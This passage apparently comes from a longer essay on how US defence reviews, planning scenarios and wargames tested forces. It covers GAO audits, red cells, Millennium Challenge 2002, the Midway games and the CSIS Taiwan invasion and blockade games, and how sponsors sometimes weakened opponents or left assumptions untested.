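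Adding more scenarios may not solve the problem. By 2010 the department was testing its forces against several combinations of wars. Gunzinger suggests that this may have let the services pick the cases that supported their existing programmes, though he does not present it as a documented practice.

The political scientist Arnold Kanter, whom Fitzsimmons cites, described a similar effect from the 1960s. President Eisenhower's strategy had relied mainly on nuclear weapons, so a service that wanted more conventional forces had to attack the strategy itself. President Kennedy's strategy of "flexible response" called for forces that could meet many kinds of threat. Every service could then say that its favourite programme gave the country another option, and the Secretary had to refute these claims one by one.

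This is a problem for Davis's capabilities-based planning. A wide range of test cases exposes a weak force only if the force is tested against all of them, or if someone other than its owner chooses among them. If the owner chooses, a longer list makes it easier to find a favourable case.

Gunzinger himself wants more long-range unmanned aircraft, undersea systems and directed-energy weapons, and scenarios without nearby bases would favour at least the first of these. His criticism may still be right, but his preferences show that reformers also have programmes to promote.

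*The History and Politics of Defense Reviews* (Cohen 2018), an Air Force-sponsored RAND study, gives more weight to politics. Cohen examined a dozen official and outside reviews and found that the Army, Navy and Air Force departments kept roughly equal shares of the budget whatever the reviews recommended. The one major shift came in the mid-2000s, when the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan raised the Army's share.

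Few large programmes began or ended during a review. The Pentagon kept the Army's heavy Crusader artillery system through the 2001 review, even though that review emphasised rapid deployment, and cancelled Crusader the following year. Gates stopped buying the F-22 fighter in 2009, before the next review was properly under way. Some observers told Cohen that Gates acted early partly because he knew the review process was badly suited to such decisions.

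Cohen attributes this to the number of people inside and outside the Pentagon whom a review has to satisfy. During the 2014 review, the policy office wanted to cut the Army sharply. General Ray Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, resisted, and according to some observers the Pentagon's leaders feared that he would take the dispute to Congress. The deputy secretary gave way. Senator Kelly Ayotte, whose husband had flown the A-10 attack aircraft, blocked the Air Force's attempt to retire it. Neither Odierno nor Ayotte had to alter a scenario to protect these forces.

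The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs had reached much the same conclusion in a 2016 memorandum that GAO cites. They wrote that wars and budget cuts, rather than the scenario process, had caused the large shifts in spending since the Cold War.

Cohen also argues that reluctance to change may be prudent. Of the 66 checkable predictions he found in the reviews from 1993 onwards, he rated 40 as true and only eight as false. But most of these predictions were about slow trends, and the reviews did not mention the shocks that determined where American forces fought, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. A country that cannot foresee its next war has reason to keep a mixed force and change it gradually. Cohen notes that if Donald Rumsfeld had carried out his plans for much smaller land forces, the United States would arguably have had even more trouble in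 Iraq and Afghanistan.

That is a good argument against relying entirely on one forecast, but it does not justify leaving assumptions untested. A ministry can learn that its plan would fail with only four days' warning and still decide, after weighing the cost, to leave the force as it is.

### Tailoring and its rivals

The services gave GAO two comparatively innocent reasons for testing so few alternatives. They said they had few analysts, and they believed they could change only a small part of their spending from one year to the next, because most of it went on pay, existing forces, contracts, support for industry and legal obligations. A commander with six analysts might sensibly refuse to assign three of them to study a force that the service could never afford.

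Both explanations are plausible, but they do not fit well with the Pentagon's official reply to the audit, which said that the services routinely carried out sensitivity analyses for their own use. If so, they had the staff for at least some of this work and did not always share it. That fits the fear of losing forces better than it fits a shortage of people. Secrecy rules may also explain why the services did not share their analyses, since officials told GAO that these rules increasingly hindered sharing. GAO accepted that the services did some sensitivity analysis but maintained that important assumptions remained untested.

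A fixed budget is also a weak reason not to vary an assumption such as readiness. Even if the Secretary cannot buy anything new this year, he needs to know how much risk he is running with his current forces.

The pursuit of consensus explains more. Compromises among the drafters can bring favoured programmes into a scenario without any service manipulating it. An official who adds a squadron to keep the Air Force happy produces the same document as one who gives in to Air Force pressure, but the remedies differ. A chairman willing to overrule people could prevent the compromise, but resisting the pressure might require an author with no stake in the result.

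The Pentagon asked GAO to acknowledge that the process was poorly implemented, not fundamentally unsound. Poor management clearly did some of the damage, since two of the three managing offices had left and the documents were out of date. But analysts were already neglecting the alternative settings for key variables by 2005, when all three offices were still taking part. According to Fitzsimmons, the process reached its peak influence only later, in 2009 or 2010. Better management might therefore have kept the scenarios up to date without persuading anyone to vary them.

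The 2005 episode also makes it harder to blame the services alone. According to Fitzsimmons, the analysts who ignored the alternative settings were working on joint studies of the services' forces. They had less reason to protect a particular ship or aircraft. Perhaps they kept to the standard case because each extra run of a complicated model took too long.

The services probably tailored scenarios to some extent. They had motive and opportunity, and officials who worked with them say they did. The evidence does not show that tailoring was the main reason the force changed so little, because Congress, the budget and current wars would have prevented much change even with perfect scenarios.

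### What interviews can establish

GAO's interviews are most convincing where officials spoke against their own interests, as when service officials admitted that the services held back analyses for fear of losing forces. The claim that services worked their favoured forces into the starting point is weaker, because GAO attributes it only to the central offices. Staff in those offices were well placed to see it happen, but they also compete with the services for influence and had run the process that failed.

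GAO does not say how many officials made each claim or name, in its public report, any scenario that a service changed to protect a programme, so a reader cannot tell whether this happened in most scenarios or only in a few notorious ones. Interviews cannot show what the Pentagon would have bought if the scenarios had been different. To find out, an auditor with access to the secret drafts could trace which service asked for each change and have analysts rerun the campaign without it. If the outcome stayed the same, the change would have been harmless, whatever the service intended.

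The insiders' accounts support GAO's but are not fully independent of one another. Fitzsimmons drew on his own experience and on more than a dozen current and former officials. Fox, who had withdrawn CAPE from the process, and Davis, who had examined it for Congress, both gave him information or comments. Cohen found that a small circle of people wrote many of the defence reviews and criticised the others when their party was out of office. Members of such a circle may agree because they are remembering the same few meetings.

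### The reforms of 2021 and 2022

GAO recommended that the Pentagon decide which scenario documents it needed and keep them current. It also recommended that the policy office require the services to explore different forces and tell them which key assumptions they must vary. Finally, it recommended that the Pentagon find a way to compare competing analyses and study the services' forces together. The Pentagon accepted all three recommendations.

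In an April 2021 memorandum, the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered the creation of an Analysis Working Group to guide the department's analytical work. In February 2022 the deputy issued a second memorandum containing standards the group had developed. GAO has summarised both memoranda.

Under the 2022 standards, a joint campaign analysis must include at least one case based on the common starting point, so that readers can compare it with other studies. The department also expects cases that depart from that starting point. When an analysis is meant to support a decision, analysts must examine several excursions, which are reruns with one or more assumptions changed. They must offer several options instead of a single recommendation, and explore other ways of fighting and other capabilities before proposing to change the strategic objectives. If a study involves a new technology, analysts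 must test how the result changes if the technology performs better or worse than expected. Anyone who asks the Secretary or the deputy for a strategic decision must point out the key assumptions and limitations.

These rules address much of what GAO had criticised, and a regulator could write similar ones for AI developers. But a service could still choose easy tests. In the invented war, planners could run several excursions, with 16, 18 and 20 days' warning, and the plan would pass each one even though it fails at 13 days. GAO had wanted the policy office to prevent this by specifying which assumptions to vary. GAO's summary of the 2022 memorandum mentions no such list, and the sensitivity analysis it describes covers the performance of new technology, not readiness or warning time.

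The Analysis Working Group might catch an evasive choice, because it has broad authority to assess any analysis behind a proposal that reaches the Secretary, the deputy or the deputy's main decision-making meeting. That gives the leadership a second opinion from people who did not carry out the study. But GAO describes this authority as covering the analysis behind a proposal, so a service could still leave an awkward study out of the proposal.

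By August 2026 GAO had marked all three recommendations as closed and implemented. For the first, it cited rules and also the Pentagon's updates to key planning scenarios and its publication of more of the accompanying concepts and data. GAO noted, however, that the memorandum did not explicitly require the department to keep these documents up to date, and that doing so would take sustained attention. It closed the second recommendation based on the new instructions, without citing a study in which a service had followed them and reached an unwelcome conclusion.

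The Pentagon's leaders tried to repair the process in 2014 and 2016, but officials told GAO that both attempts fell short. The 2018 scenario updates encouraged the services to vary certain assumptions but did not require it, and officials did not expect them to do so unless ordered. The 2022 standards are stricter about varying assumptions.

Fitzsimmons gives another reason to be cautious about what analytical rules can achieve. In the 1960s Robert McNamara introduced centralised budgeting and systematic analysis to strengthen his control over the services. One later study compared him with Eisenhower's defence secretaries, and a second compared him with Melvin Laird, who served under President Nixon and managed the department very differently. Both found that McNamara's methods gave him neither more nor less power in disputes over forces and weapons. The second study concluded that a secretary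 does best to choose a few important goals and pursue them personally. Under the 2022 standards, too, someone senior has to read the excursions and be willing to cancel a programme that fails them.

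## How wargames and red cells work, and cases where the opponent was weakened

A red cell can find a weakness that the planners have missed, but only if the people running the game let it try.

The organisation that pays for a game is its sponsor, and it often has a plan or a weapon at stake. In *Wargame Pathologies*, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) list the ways professional games go wrong, and several begin with the sponsor. They designed such games themselves for the US Navy, at the research institute CNA and the Naval War College.

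### One game from start to finish

In the plan for the invented war over the small ally, ten battalions arrive through one port, one battalion every two days, just in time to hold the capital. Suppose the staff who wrote the plan sponsor a three-day wargame about it. They may run the game themselves or have a war college, a research institute or a contractor run it.

The sponsor and the designer first agree on a purpose. "How might an enemy stop our ships?" is a good question for a game, because the players may think of something the staff missed. But the staff may mainly want to win the Navy's support for the plan and be reluctant to admit it. Weuve and colleagues accept that building support can be a legitimate purpose. They object when the designers fix the outcome in advance, because a player who tries to win then disrupts the game.

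The designer next writes the scenario brief, which sets out the starting situation, each side's aims and forces, and who commands whom. The sponsor can use the brief to influence the result without forbidding any player's moves. For example, if the game begins on the day the capital comes under attack, with all ten battalions already ashore, the enemy has lost his best chance before play starts.

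The friendly side is conventionally called Blue and the opponent Red. The umpires and other staff who run the game form the control cell. The sponsor often influences who plays. Officers who helped write the plan know it well but have reason to defend it. Junior officers playing generals tend to focus on familiar tactical details and may overlook the politics.

Officers who play Red need special preparation. One who imagines the enemy as a smaller copy of his own navy, a mistake gamers call mirror-imaging, might send Red's ships out to fight the escorts. One who follows Red's published doctrine to the letter may be just as easy to beat. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), an audit of Pentagon wargaming, found that some of the department's guides recommend intelligence analysts for the red cell. Some also recommend officers with operational experience, who may be better at turning knowledge of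 the enemy into a workable plan.

The sponsor can also have the control cell move Red's forces instead of using separate Red players. This makes it easier to keep to the timetable, but a controller has to keep the game going, whereas a real opponent would willingly end it on the first day.

Play usually proceeds in moves. In one move, for example, Blue orders its ships to sail, and Red sends a merchant ship to drop mines in the harbour mouth. The umpires see both sets of orders, decide what happens, and tell each side only what it could know. Blue learns that a ship has sunk in the channel, but not how many mines are left.

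The umpires may adjudicate by rules. Suppose they roll a die to decide how long the mines close the port. On a 1 or 2 the mines have no effect, on a 3 or 4 they close it for two days, and on a 5 or 6 for six days. A two-day closure leaves the plan one battalion short, and a six-day closure leaves it three short. Either shortfall makes the plan fail, so it fails on four of the six numbers. If the sponsor persuades the designer that only a 6 should close the port, the plan fails on just one.

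Umpires can also rely on judgement, which lets them deal with moves that the rules do not cover. Their rulings are harder to check than the table of die rolls, which any player can read and object to. If a retired admiral rules that the ally would have cleared the channel by evening, he might be right, but nobody can check his reasons unless he gives them.

A computer model can also contain hidden assumptions. Robert Rubel of the Naval War College, in an essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint, recalls a game in which Blue's air commanders kept complaining about their results. The staff investigated and found that the program rated Blue's tactical aircraft as only 25 per cent effective at night. Somebody had entered the figure before night-vision goggles and infrared imaging were introduced. Nobody had meant to weaken Blue, and the staff checked only because the commanders complained.

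A military game also has to end when its participants are due to leave, even if neither side has won. If mines close the port on the first morning, the officers playing the supply staff have nothing to do, so the director may announce that two weeks have passed and the port is open. Rubel writes that directors almost always skip ahead when time runs short, and that hardly any game report mentions the distortion.

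Analysts meanwhile record the orders, the reasons for them and the umpires' rulings, and question the players afterwards. Stephen Downes-Martin, also of the Naval War College, reckons that 90 per cent of the data is in the players' heads and is lost unless someone collects it at once. If nobody records that the director reopened the port, a later reader may conclude that the plan worked despite the mines.

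Finally, the organisation that ran the game sends a report to the sponsor, which is free to ignore it or to announce that the game "validated" the plan. Weuve and colleagues consider such an announcement bad analysis, because a game raises issues but does not prove anything. Pentagon officials likewise told GAO that no single game should justify a major decision.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran an exercise called Millennium Challenge. Congress had required it two years earlier, and it involved 13,000 troops, according to Wikipedia's *Millennium Challenge 2002*. In the scenario, set in 2007, the United States faced an invented country on the Persian Gulf. The command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", the idea that American forces with superior information could strike quickly at whatever an enemy depended on most, without first wearing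 down its army.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, played a rebellious Red general who controlled the south of the country. He described what happened in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. He is a party to the dispute, but he quotes the controllers' own messages and rates several of their restrictions as minor. He also quotes the analysis plan, in which the command defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of its concept but did not include rejecting it.

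Blue gave Red's general an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. The general had tried twice to open talks, more American ships were entering the Gulf, and the United States had announced a policy of striking first, so he decided to strike first. He had rehearsed the attack the day before with about two-thirds of the aircraft, and Blue had not reacted. Couriers carried his most sensitive messages, and airfields signalled to pilots with lights, so Blue's listening systems had little to pick up.

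Red then hit the American fleet with missiles. OODA Loop describes an attack on a fleet of 16 ships, while The National Interest's *19 Warships, Including a Navy Aircraft Carrier, Were 'Sunk' in 10 Minutes* gives the number as 19.

A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface ships assessed the damage and judged that the losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The control group accepted the loss of only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. It declared that several other ships he had judged out of action were fully operational. According to Van Riper, the controllers worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue.

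An error in the simulation favoured Red by preventing Blue's defences from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When the naval officer learned of this, he removed every hit by such a missile and recalculated. This reversed the loss of only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, so the error cannot explain why the controllers restored most of the fleet.

Micah Zenko, who has written a book about red teams, gave The Spokesman-Review a more sympathetic explanation. Joint Forces Command had to run an extremely complex event, and it would refloat the fleet if necessary. About a fifth of the forces were taking part in live exercises at American bases, and those exercises had to continue even though the simulated fleet had sunk.

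Refloating the ships did not have to ruin the experiment, because the analysts could have recorded the loss as a finding and restarted the game to study the landings. But the controllers also restricted Red before and after the attack. The table lists their reasons, as reported by Van Riper.

| What Red wanted to do | Ruling | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Lay mines and fire on American ships as Blue's forces arrived | Refused | Blue could not revise its orders in the interval before play began |
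| Start attacks at night | Barred from 9 pm to 9 am | Too few staff to run the game around the clock |
| Shoot down a transport aircraft during the deployment | Refused | The computer handling the deployment had too little memory to change the run |
| Use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland | Refused | It did not suit the Red general's character; later, Blue's response would have been too secret for the exercise |
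| Command its own forces after 29 July | Exercise director took over | Blue was not ready to land, and the simulation had to match the live events |

Most of these reasons are practical, and none of them is that Red's move would have failed. The objection about the general's character comes closest to a judgement about the enemy, but Van Riper replied that the character profile he was given clearly included a willingness to use chemical weapons.

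From 29 July the director bypassed Van Riper and sent his instructions to Red's chief of staff. The controllers planned to turn on Red's air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and then to turn off any that survived. In early August Blue could not assemble enough troops to take four islands, so the controllers had Red's garrisons surrender on two of them. When Blue failed to find Red's commander, the controllers scripted his position each day until an American raid killed him on 9 August, as scheduled.

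Blue had weapons that did not yet exist. It fired 67 more missile interceptors than it would have owned in 2007, even with the first batch delivered a year early. Van Riper warned readers not to draw conclusions from Blue's success in missile defence.

He thought the result was certain by 31 July at the latest, and that the command could credibly present Millennium Challenge only as a training exercise. According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command acknowledged in its own review that it had constrained free play to give Blue a victory. But the final report also called the event "a major milestone" and played down the loss of the ships, according to The National Interest.

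A critique in War on the Rocks blames the command's leaders, who had no experience of wargaming or experiments and combined a discussion game, an experiment and a live exercise in one event. That explanation fits the reasons in the table. The director of a small game could have stopped after the missile attack and spent a day discussing it, but this event had real troops waiting to take part.

The blog Naval Gazing (2018) blames Van Riper, whom it calls an "ego-tripping general", and argues that small boats are too fragile to stand up to proper warships, though it later noted a reader's objection that it might have been unfair. But Van Riper reported that his small boats had "minimal effects", and the damage assessment counted missile hits.

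The simulation was too crude to show whether such an attack would work against a real fleet. The command also could not learn whether its concept worked against an enemy who fought back, because after 29 July nobody was free to play such an enemy.

### The games before Midway

From 1 to 4 May 1942, Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku's commanders wargamed their planned attack on Midway aboard the battleship *Yamato*. They intended to seize the island and destroy the American fleet when it came to the rescue. Yamamoto's chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, ran the game and was its chief umpire (Naval War College Museum, *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!*, 2021), so he was judging a plan that his own commander wanted to carry out.

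Accounts of Japan's wargame before Midway usually describe two reversals of its results. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Admiral Nimitz later did, with results close to the real battle's. The umpire ruled his actions "impossible" and restored the Japanese losses.

The other reversal concerned an attack on the Japanese carriers by bombers from Midway itself. The dice gave the bombers nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*, and the *Kaga* was back in service for a later operation against Fiji and Samoa. The story comes largely from a book that two Japanese naval officers, Fuchida Mitsuo and Okumiya Masatake, published after the war, when they knew how the battle had ended.

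A month after the games, American aircraft sank both ships and two other carriers. The Naval War College Museum quotes Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, historians of the battle, who call the games "four days of scripted silliness".

There is nevertheless a case for Ugaki's ruling on the bombers. In the real battle, aircraft based on Midway attacked the carriers repeatedly and did not hit one, so even three hits were generous to the Americans. Overruling very unlikely dice results is part of an umpire's job, provided he would also overrule those that favour his own side. Matthew Caffrey, a historian of wargaming, partly accepts this defence.

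The games also led to an order for Vice Admiral Nagumo, who commanded the Japanese carriers, to keep half his torpedo bombers armed for use against ships in case American carriers appeared unexpectedly. On the morning of the battle, before his scouts had reported any American carriers, he began rearming those bombers to attack the island. A fairer umpire might not have prevented this mistake, since the games had already produced the right order, but a crushing defeat in the games might have made Nagumo more reluctant to depart from that order.

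Luck also makes the game look like a better prediction than it was. Three squadrons of American dive-bombers arrived over the carriers at almost the same moment, which no umpire could have foreseen. Cox (2017), in *The Victory*, calls it a "total fluke". Less than an hour or so earlier, the Americans had been heading for disaster.

The ruling against the American player is harder to excuse. When the Japanese attacked, Nimitz's carriers were already waiting north-east of Midway because his codebreakers had read Japanese signals. Yamamoto had refused to consider that the Americans might know his plan. If the umpire thought the move impossible because the Americans could not know of the attack in time, he had found the assumption on which the operation depended. He could have let the move stand and asked what Japan would do if the Americans did know.

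### Opponents who were free to win

Officers at the US Naval War College had by then been playing wargames against Japan for about two decades. In early games the American fleet often sailed straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines, and it tended to arrive weakened and far from any dockyard. Later players advanced more slowly and captured island bases on the way, much as the Navy did in the war. The Pentagon says these games were important to its planning for the Pacific. Nimitz, a graduate of the college, said afterwards that only Japan's suicide aircraft had come as a surprise in the war.

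He was complimenting his old college, and the games had missed other things. For example, the officers playing Japan could not use its long-range torpedo to full effect because the US Navy did not know its range. Even a red cell that is free to win will be too weak if nobody knows the enemy's capabilities.

In June 1983 the Pentagon held Proud Prophet, a secret nuclear war game. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, took part. The political scientist Paul Bracken writes in a later book that Blue tried limited nuclear strikes, hoping that Red, the Soviet side, would back down. Red struck back harder, and the simulated war that followed killed about half a billion people. Bracken believes the experience turned officials against such strikes and softened their public language. But much of the official record remains secret, and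 these officials had other reasons to fear a nuclear war that year.

Leaders can also watch a strong Red team win and go ahead with their plan anyway. In 1964 the Joint Chiefs ran two games on Vietnam in the SIGMA series, with senior officials among the players. Blue gradually increased the pressure on North Vietnam and bombed it. Red refused to give in and escalated the fighting in the South, leaving Blue to choose between a larger war and a retreat. The United States began sustained bombing of the North in March 1965 and landed its first combat units in the South the same month.

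Some officials may have taken SIGMA's warning seriously and still thought that letting the government in Saigon collapse would be worse, though historians often describe the warning as ignored. The red cell had shown officials what was wrong with their policy but had not offered an alternative.

### What reviewers say about weak opponents

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the department's red teams in 2003. It used the term broadly, for both teams that play an enemy and advisers who challenge a plan. The board warned that a red team can fail because it does not take its work seriously, or because the organisation it should be challenging takes control of it. A team can also be so remote from the decision that nobody listens, or lose its leaders' trust by leaking what it finds. A red cell therefore needs both independence from its sponsor and a way to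 get its findings to someone who can change the plan.

Rubel is more pessimistic about sponsors. In the essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint, he describes sponsors who work out the plan and its results before the game and choose the participants and moderators themselves. The "game" is then a discussion of results the sponsor has prepared. He suggests recognising such a game by checking whether the report describes events, such as battles and decisions, or only what people said.

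He thinks the problem is probably incurable as long as large contracts, organisational power and careers are at stake. His best suggestion is that the Pentagon or Congress appoint a kind of inspector general to observe and report on major games. Two decades later, GAO found that no central office oversaw all the department's games.

An inspector would also have to ask what each game was for. Weuve and colleagues call a game "healthy" if it meets its objectives, so a game designed only to win over sceptics could qualify. They recognise this and warn that a healthy game can still have harmful side effects. They drew their list from their own memories of past failures, and describe it as a starting point for analysis that is not strictly scientific. In a monograph for the US Army's staff college, Lieutenant Colonel Hanson nevertheless recommends the list as a standard for designing and judging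 games.

For its 2023 audit, GAO drew on more than 50 organisations and observed two large games. It found that several organisations had trouble finding qualified people to play the enemy. Most of these experts come from the intelligence agencies and are already in demand for many games, and no military service had standard training or qualifications for them. Red can therefore be weak because of a staff shortage, even when the sponsor would welcome a strong opponent.

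Officials at the Naval War College and the Marine Corps' wargaming laboratory also told the auditors that they could resist pressure from sponsors because they and their sponsors answered to different commanders. Other organisations inside the Pentagon might find that harder. Contractors have a financial reason to please the client, and one regional or functional command suspected an aerospace company of using a game to promote systems it sold.

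Outside research institutes that work mainly for the government can turn down a game if the sponsor compromises their objectivity, but they may lack access to secret information. In one game, an institute could not adjudicate the moves properly because it did not know about certain underwater capabilities. The organisations best placed to be both informed and independent also lack capacity. The Naval War College can meet only about 40 per cent of the requests it receives, and a sponsor it turns away might turn to a more accommodating provider.

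The Pentagon agreed with all ten of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has since closed three. The Navy introduced qualifications for the people who direct, develop and analyse games, and signed an agreement that secures intelligence support for its red cells. The Air Force and Space Force set education standards for wargaming staff. The Army planned a course for red cell players but said its measures depended on extra funding.

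One of the seven open recommendations is to study the risks of using different providers, and as of December 2025 the Pentagon had given GAO no update on it. Better training should produce stronger Red players, but it will not protect them from a sponsor who dislikes the result. *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022), a commentary from the think tank CNAS, goes further and calls for one central organisation, because many games rest on bad data and reflect institutional and personal bias. A central organisation would depend less on any one service's budget, but it would still work for the Pentagon.

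### The games nobody hears about

Outsiders know about Millennium Challenge because Van Riper complained, and even then his report took 22 years to become public, with parts blacked out. If a sponsor quietly weakens Red and no player objects, there may be no record of it. The Midway games, and how Ugaki counted the hits in them, are famous because Japan lost the battle.

Well-known successes are no more representative of wargames than well-known failures. The Naval War College has more reason to publicize that its games prepared Nimitz for the Pacific than to publicize games that taught its students something false.

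The Pentagon's records do not yet provide a fairer sample. Most games are secret, and most organisations do not have to submit their results to the department's central collection. Several officials who worked on wargames for the services told GAO they did not know the collection existed. The Pentagon began a campaign to revive wargaming in 2015. Five years later, a practitioner wrote in War on the Rocks that nobody yet knew whether the department's games were working.

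No one can therefore say how often sponsors weaken the opponent, or how many reversals are honest corrections, as Ugaki's may have been. To find out, a reviewer with the right clearances could take a random sample of routine games and count how many rulings umpires reversed and how many of those reversals helped the sponsor. The reviewer would still miss unrecorded rulings, and moves that Red's players never tried because they knew what the sponsor wanted. Playing the same game many times with different people avoids some of these problems.

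## What repeated and experimental games can measure

Suppose the rules and players of the game about the invented war give Red a 30 per cent chance of closing the port and defeating the plan in each play. A sponsor who runs the game once has a 70 per cent chance of seeing the plan succeed. If he runs it three times with new players, he still has a 34 per cent chance of seeing it succeed every time. The chance of missing the problem altogether falls below 3 per cent only after ten plays.

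One play of a wargame is one observation, even if it involves 50 officers and lasts a week, because a bad decision on the first morning affects all the later moves. The sponsor has to repeat the game under the same conditions to learn how much the result depends on the players. Measuring the effect of an assumption requires excursions, which are versions of the game with that assumption changed. The sponsor also needs to assign players to versions at random, so that differences between the players aren't mistaken for the effect of the assumption.

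### An invasion of Taiwan, played 24 times

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a repeated game in unusual detail. The game, about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2026, was played 24 times. Each turn covered three and a half days of war, so that a play could fit into a single day. Most plays lasted about six turns, or three weeks of fighting.

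The team used published data and wrote rules for most kinds of combat instead of leaving the outcomes to the umpires. For example, to decide how many anti-ship missiles would get through a fleet's defences, it assumed that the ships fire two interceptors at each incoming missile and that each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, so at least one hits 91 per cent of the time. It also allowed for missiles that malfunction or are stopped by jamming and last-ditch defences, and for rare blunders on either side. The players rolled a 20-sided die for each salvo of 25 supersonic missiles. On a roll of 1 to 6 no missile hit, and on a 20 the salvo destroyed the whole group of ships.

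Readers can dispute the rules because they are public. Cancian and colleagues report that about 7 per cent of supersonic missiles get through on average under the rules, while 27 per cent of missiles hit in past attacks on ships that were alert and defending themselves. They also ran excursions in which a quarter of the missiles got through. That change hurt China more because it had more ships exposed.

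The plays also show how misleading a single game can be. In one, the Chinese player tried to guard his own coast while invading Taiwan, and lost the entire invasion fleet in one turn. If the researchers had stopped there, they would have concluded that an invasion was hopeless. In the plays with assumptions that favoured China, American aircraft losses ranged from 90 to 774, mainly because some American teams rushed reinforcements to bases near Taiwan while others held them back.

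| Scenario | Plays | Changes from the base scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | None | Two clear Chinese defeats, one stalemate going against China |
| Pessimistic | 18 or 19 | A key American missile cannot hit ships; most plays add delays or weaknesses among the defenders | Three clear Chinese defeats, otherwise stalemates |
| Optimistic | 2 | Four changes in one play and seven in the other, mostly favouring the defenders | Two clear Chinese defeats |
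| Taiwan alone | 1 | No other country fights for Taiwan | China takes Taipei after ten weeks |
| "Ragnarok" | 1 | Japan refuses the use of its bases, and China neutralises American bombers | Chinese victory |

The report gives the number of pessimistic plays as 19 in one place and 18 in another, but subtracting the other rows from the total leaves only 17, and the report breaks down the results of only 15. None of these versions includes a Chinese victory, so the main finding stands. But readers need the right total to work out how often a stalemate leaned towards China.

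The base scenario was also played only three times. Even if China won 63 per cent of such games, three in a row without a Chinese win would happen about one time in 20. The pessimistic plays are better evidence that the defence is robust, because China did not win any of them outright even though conditions favoured it more.

### What the excursions added

The team did not know at first which assumptions would matter most. After several plays it noticed how much depended on the JASSM-ER, an American air-launched cruise missile. The United States had only about 450 of its specialised long-range anti-ship missiles, and it used them all within a week in every base play. It had thousands of JASSM-ERs, but public documents did not make clear whether they could hit a moving ship. The base scenario assumed that they could, to a limited extent, so the team removed this ability in all the pessimistic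 plays.

The CSIS team identified the assumption that contributed most to its favourable result and then tested the result without it. In its "Ragnarok" scenario, it went further and looked for the conditions under which China would win despite American intervention. GAO's officials described nearly the opposite practice at the Pentagon, where services avoided analyses that might count against their programmes.

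The excursions are less useful for measuring the effect of any one assumption. The team identified 25 uncertain factors, which give about 33.5 million scenarios even with only two values each, and most of the pessimistic plays changed at least four assumptions at once. A few plays allow a closer comparison. Three share the same four pessimistic assumptions, and two others use those four and add only a US Marine regiment stationed on Taiwan before the war. But the teams might have fought differently for reasons unrelated to the marines.

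Cancian and colleagues warn against this mistake with an example. In two plays that differed only in the competence of Taiwan's army, one team fired its missiles as fast as possible and the other saved them. A careless analyst might conclude that a weaker Taiwanese army makes its allies use up missiles faster. Cancian and colleagues therefore do not claim to have proved cause and effect. Their scorecard of how much each assumption matters is based on their judgement after watching the plays.

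The rules also changed slightly in response to players' comments, according to the chapter on method, although the summary says that the same rules applied from the first play to the last. For example, players with experience in the Pacific pointed out that the US Navy always keeps submarines in the Philippine Sea, so the team added them. This probably made the game more realistic but made early and late plays harder to compare.

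### Who played, and what the team decided for them

The players included retired officers, think-tank experts and government officials, according to Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost*. The designers also played. They knew the weapons and played quickly, but they tended to settle on the strategies they already thought best, so they brought in outsiders to try others. Most of the outsiders' new ideas failed, but a few improved on the designers' play.

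The staff then scored the results, sometimes after playing a few more turns on their own. The same small group therefore chose the assumptions, wrote the rules, took part in the games and judged who was winning. CSIS has no fleet to protect, so it has less reason than the Navy to favour a particular answer. But an independent scorer would have been easy to add, and would have been especially useful for the stalemates, where the result was a matter of opinion. The games also portrayed China as Washington experts imagine it, and repeating the game 24 times does not correct an error that all the players share.

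Some of the most important decisions never came up in play. The team assumed that China had decided to invade and that Taiwan would resist, fixed in advance the conditions under which Japan would join the war, and left out nuclear escalation. The 24 plays therefore give no information about how likely an invasion is, or whether Taiwan's government would surrender in the first week.

The Pentagon's secret games on Taiwan reportedly go worse for the United States than the public ones. Cancian and colleagues offer what they call informed guesses about the reasons. Some secret games may cover only the first few days, before American reinforcements arrive. Others may give China every advantage to find weak points in a plan, or rely on umpires who overestimate China. If so, the secret and public games may both be sound, since a game built to find weaknesses should produce more defeats than one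 built around the most likely assumptions. Outsiders can't check these explanations because the Pentagon does not publish its rules.

### The blockade games

CSIS later used the same approach for a less violent threat. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) reports on 26 games about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan in 2028. China's options ranged from boarding merchant ships to attacking Taiwanese, Japanese and American forces. According to Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025), five of the games were "free-play". Teams on both sides were mostly reluctant to escalate but did so. At the higher levels of violence, the United States lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships.

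The report's best-known finding is CSIS's estimate that electricity production in Taiwan, which imports most of its energy, might fall to 20 per cent of the normal level, at which point all manufacturing would stop (Defense News, *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns*, 2025).

These two findings are of different kinds. The escalation came from people making decisions under pressure, and an analyst could hardly have calculated it beforehand. The electricity estimate depends largely on fuel stocks, imports and power stations, which an analyst could work out with a spreadsheet. Players affect the estimate through how many ships they get through, but repeating the game does not make the fuel figures more accurate. Cancian and colleagues make the same distinction in their report on the invasion games, where they say the finding that China can cover Japan's military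 airfields with missiles came from their modelling, not from the wargame.

### Assigning players at random

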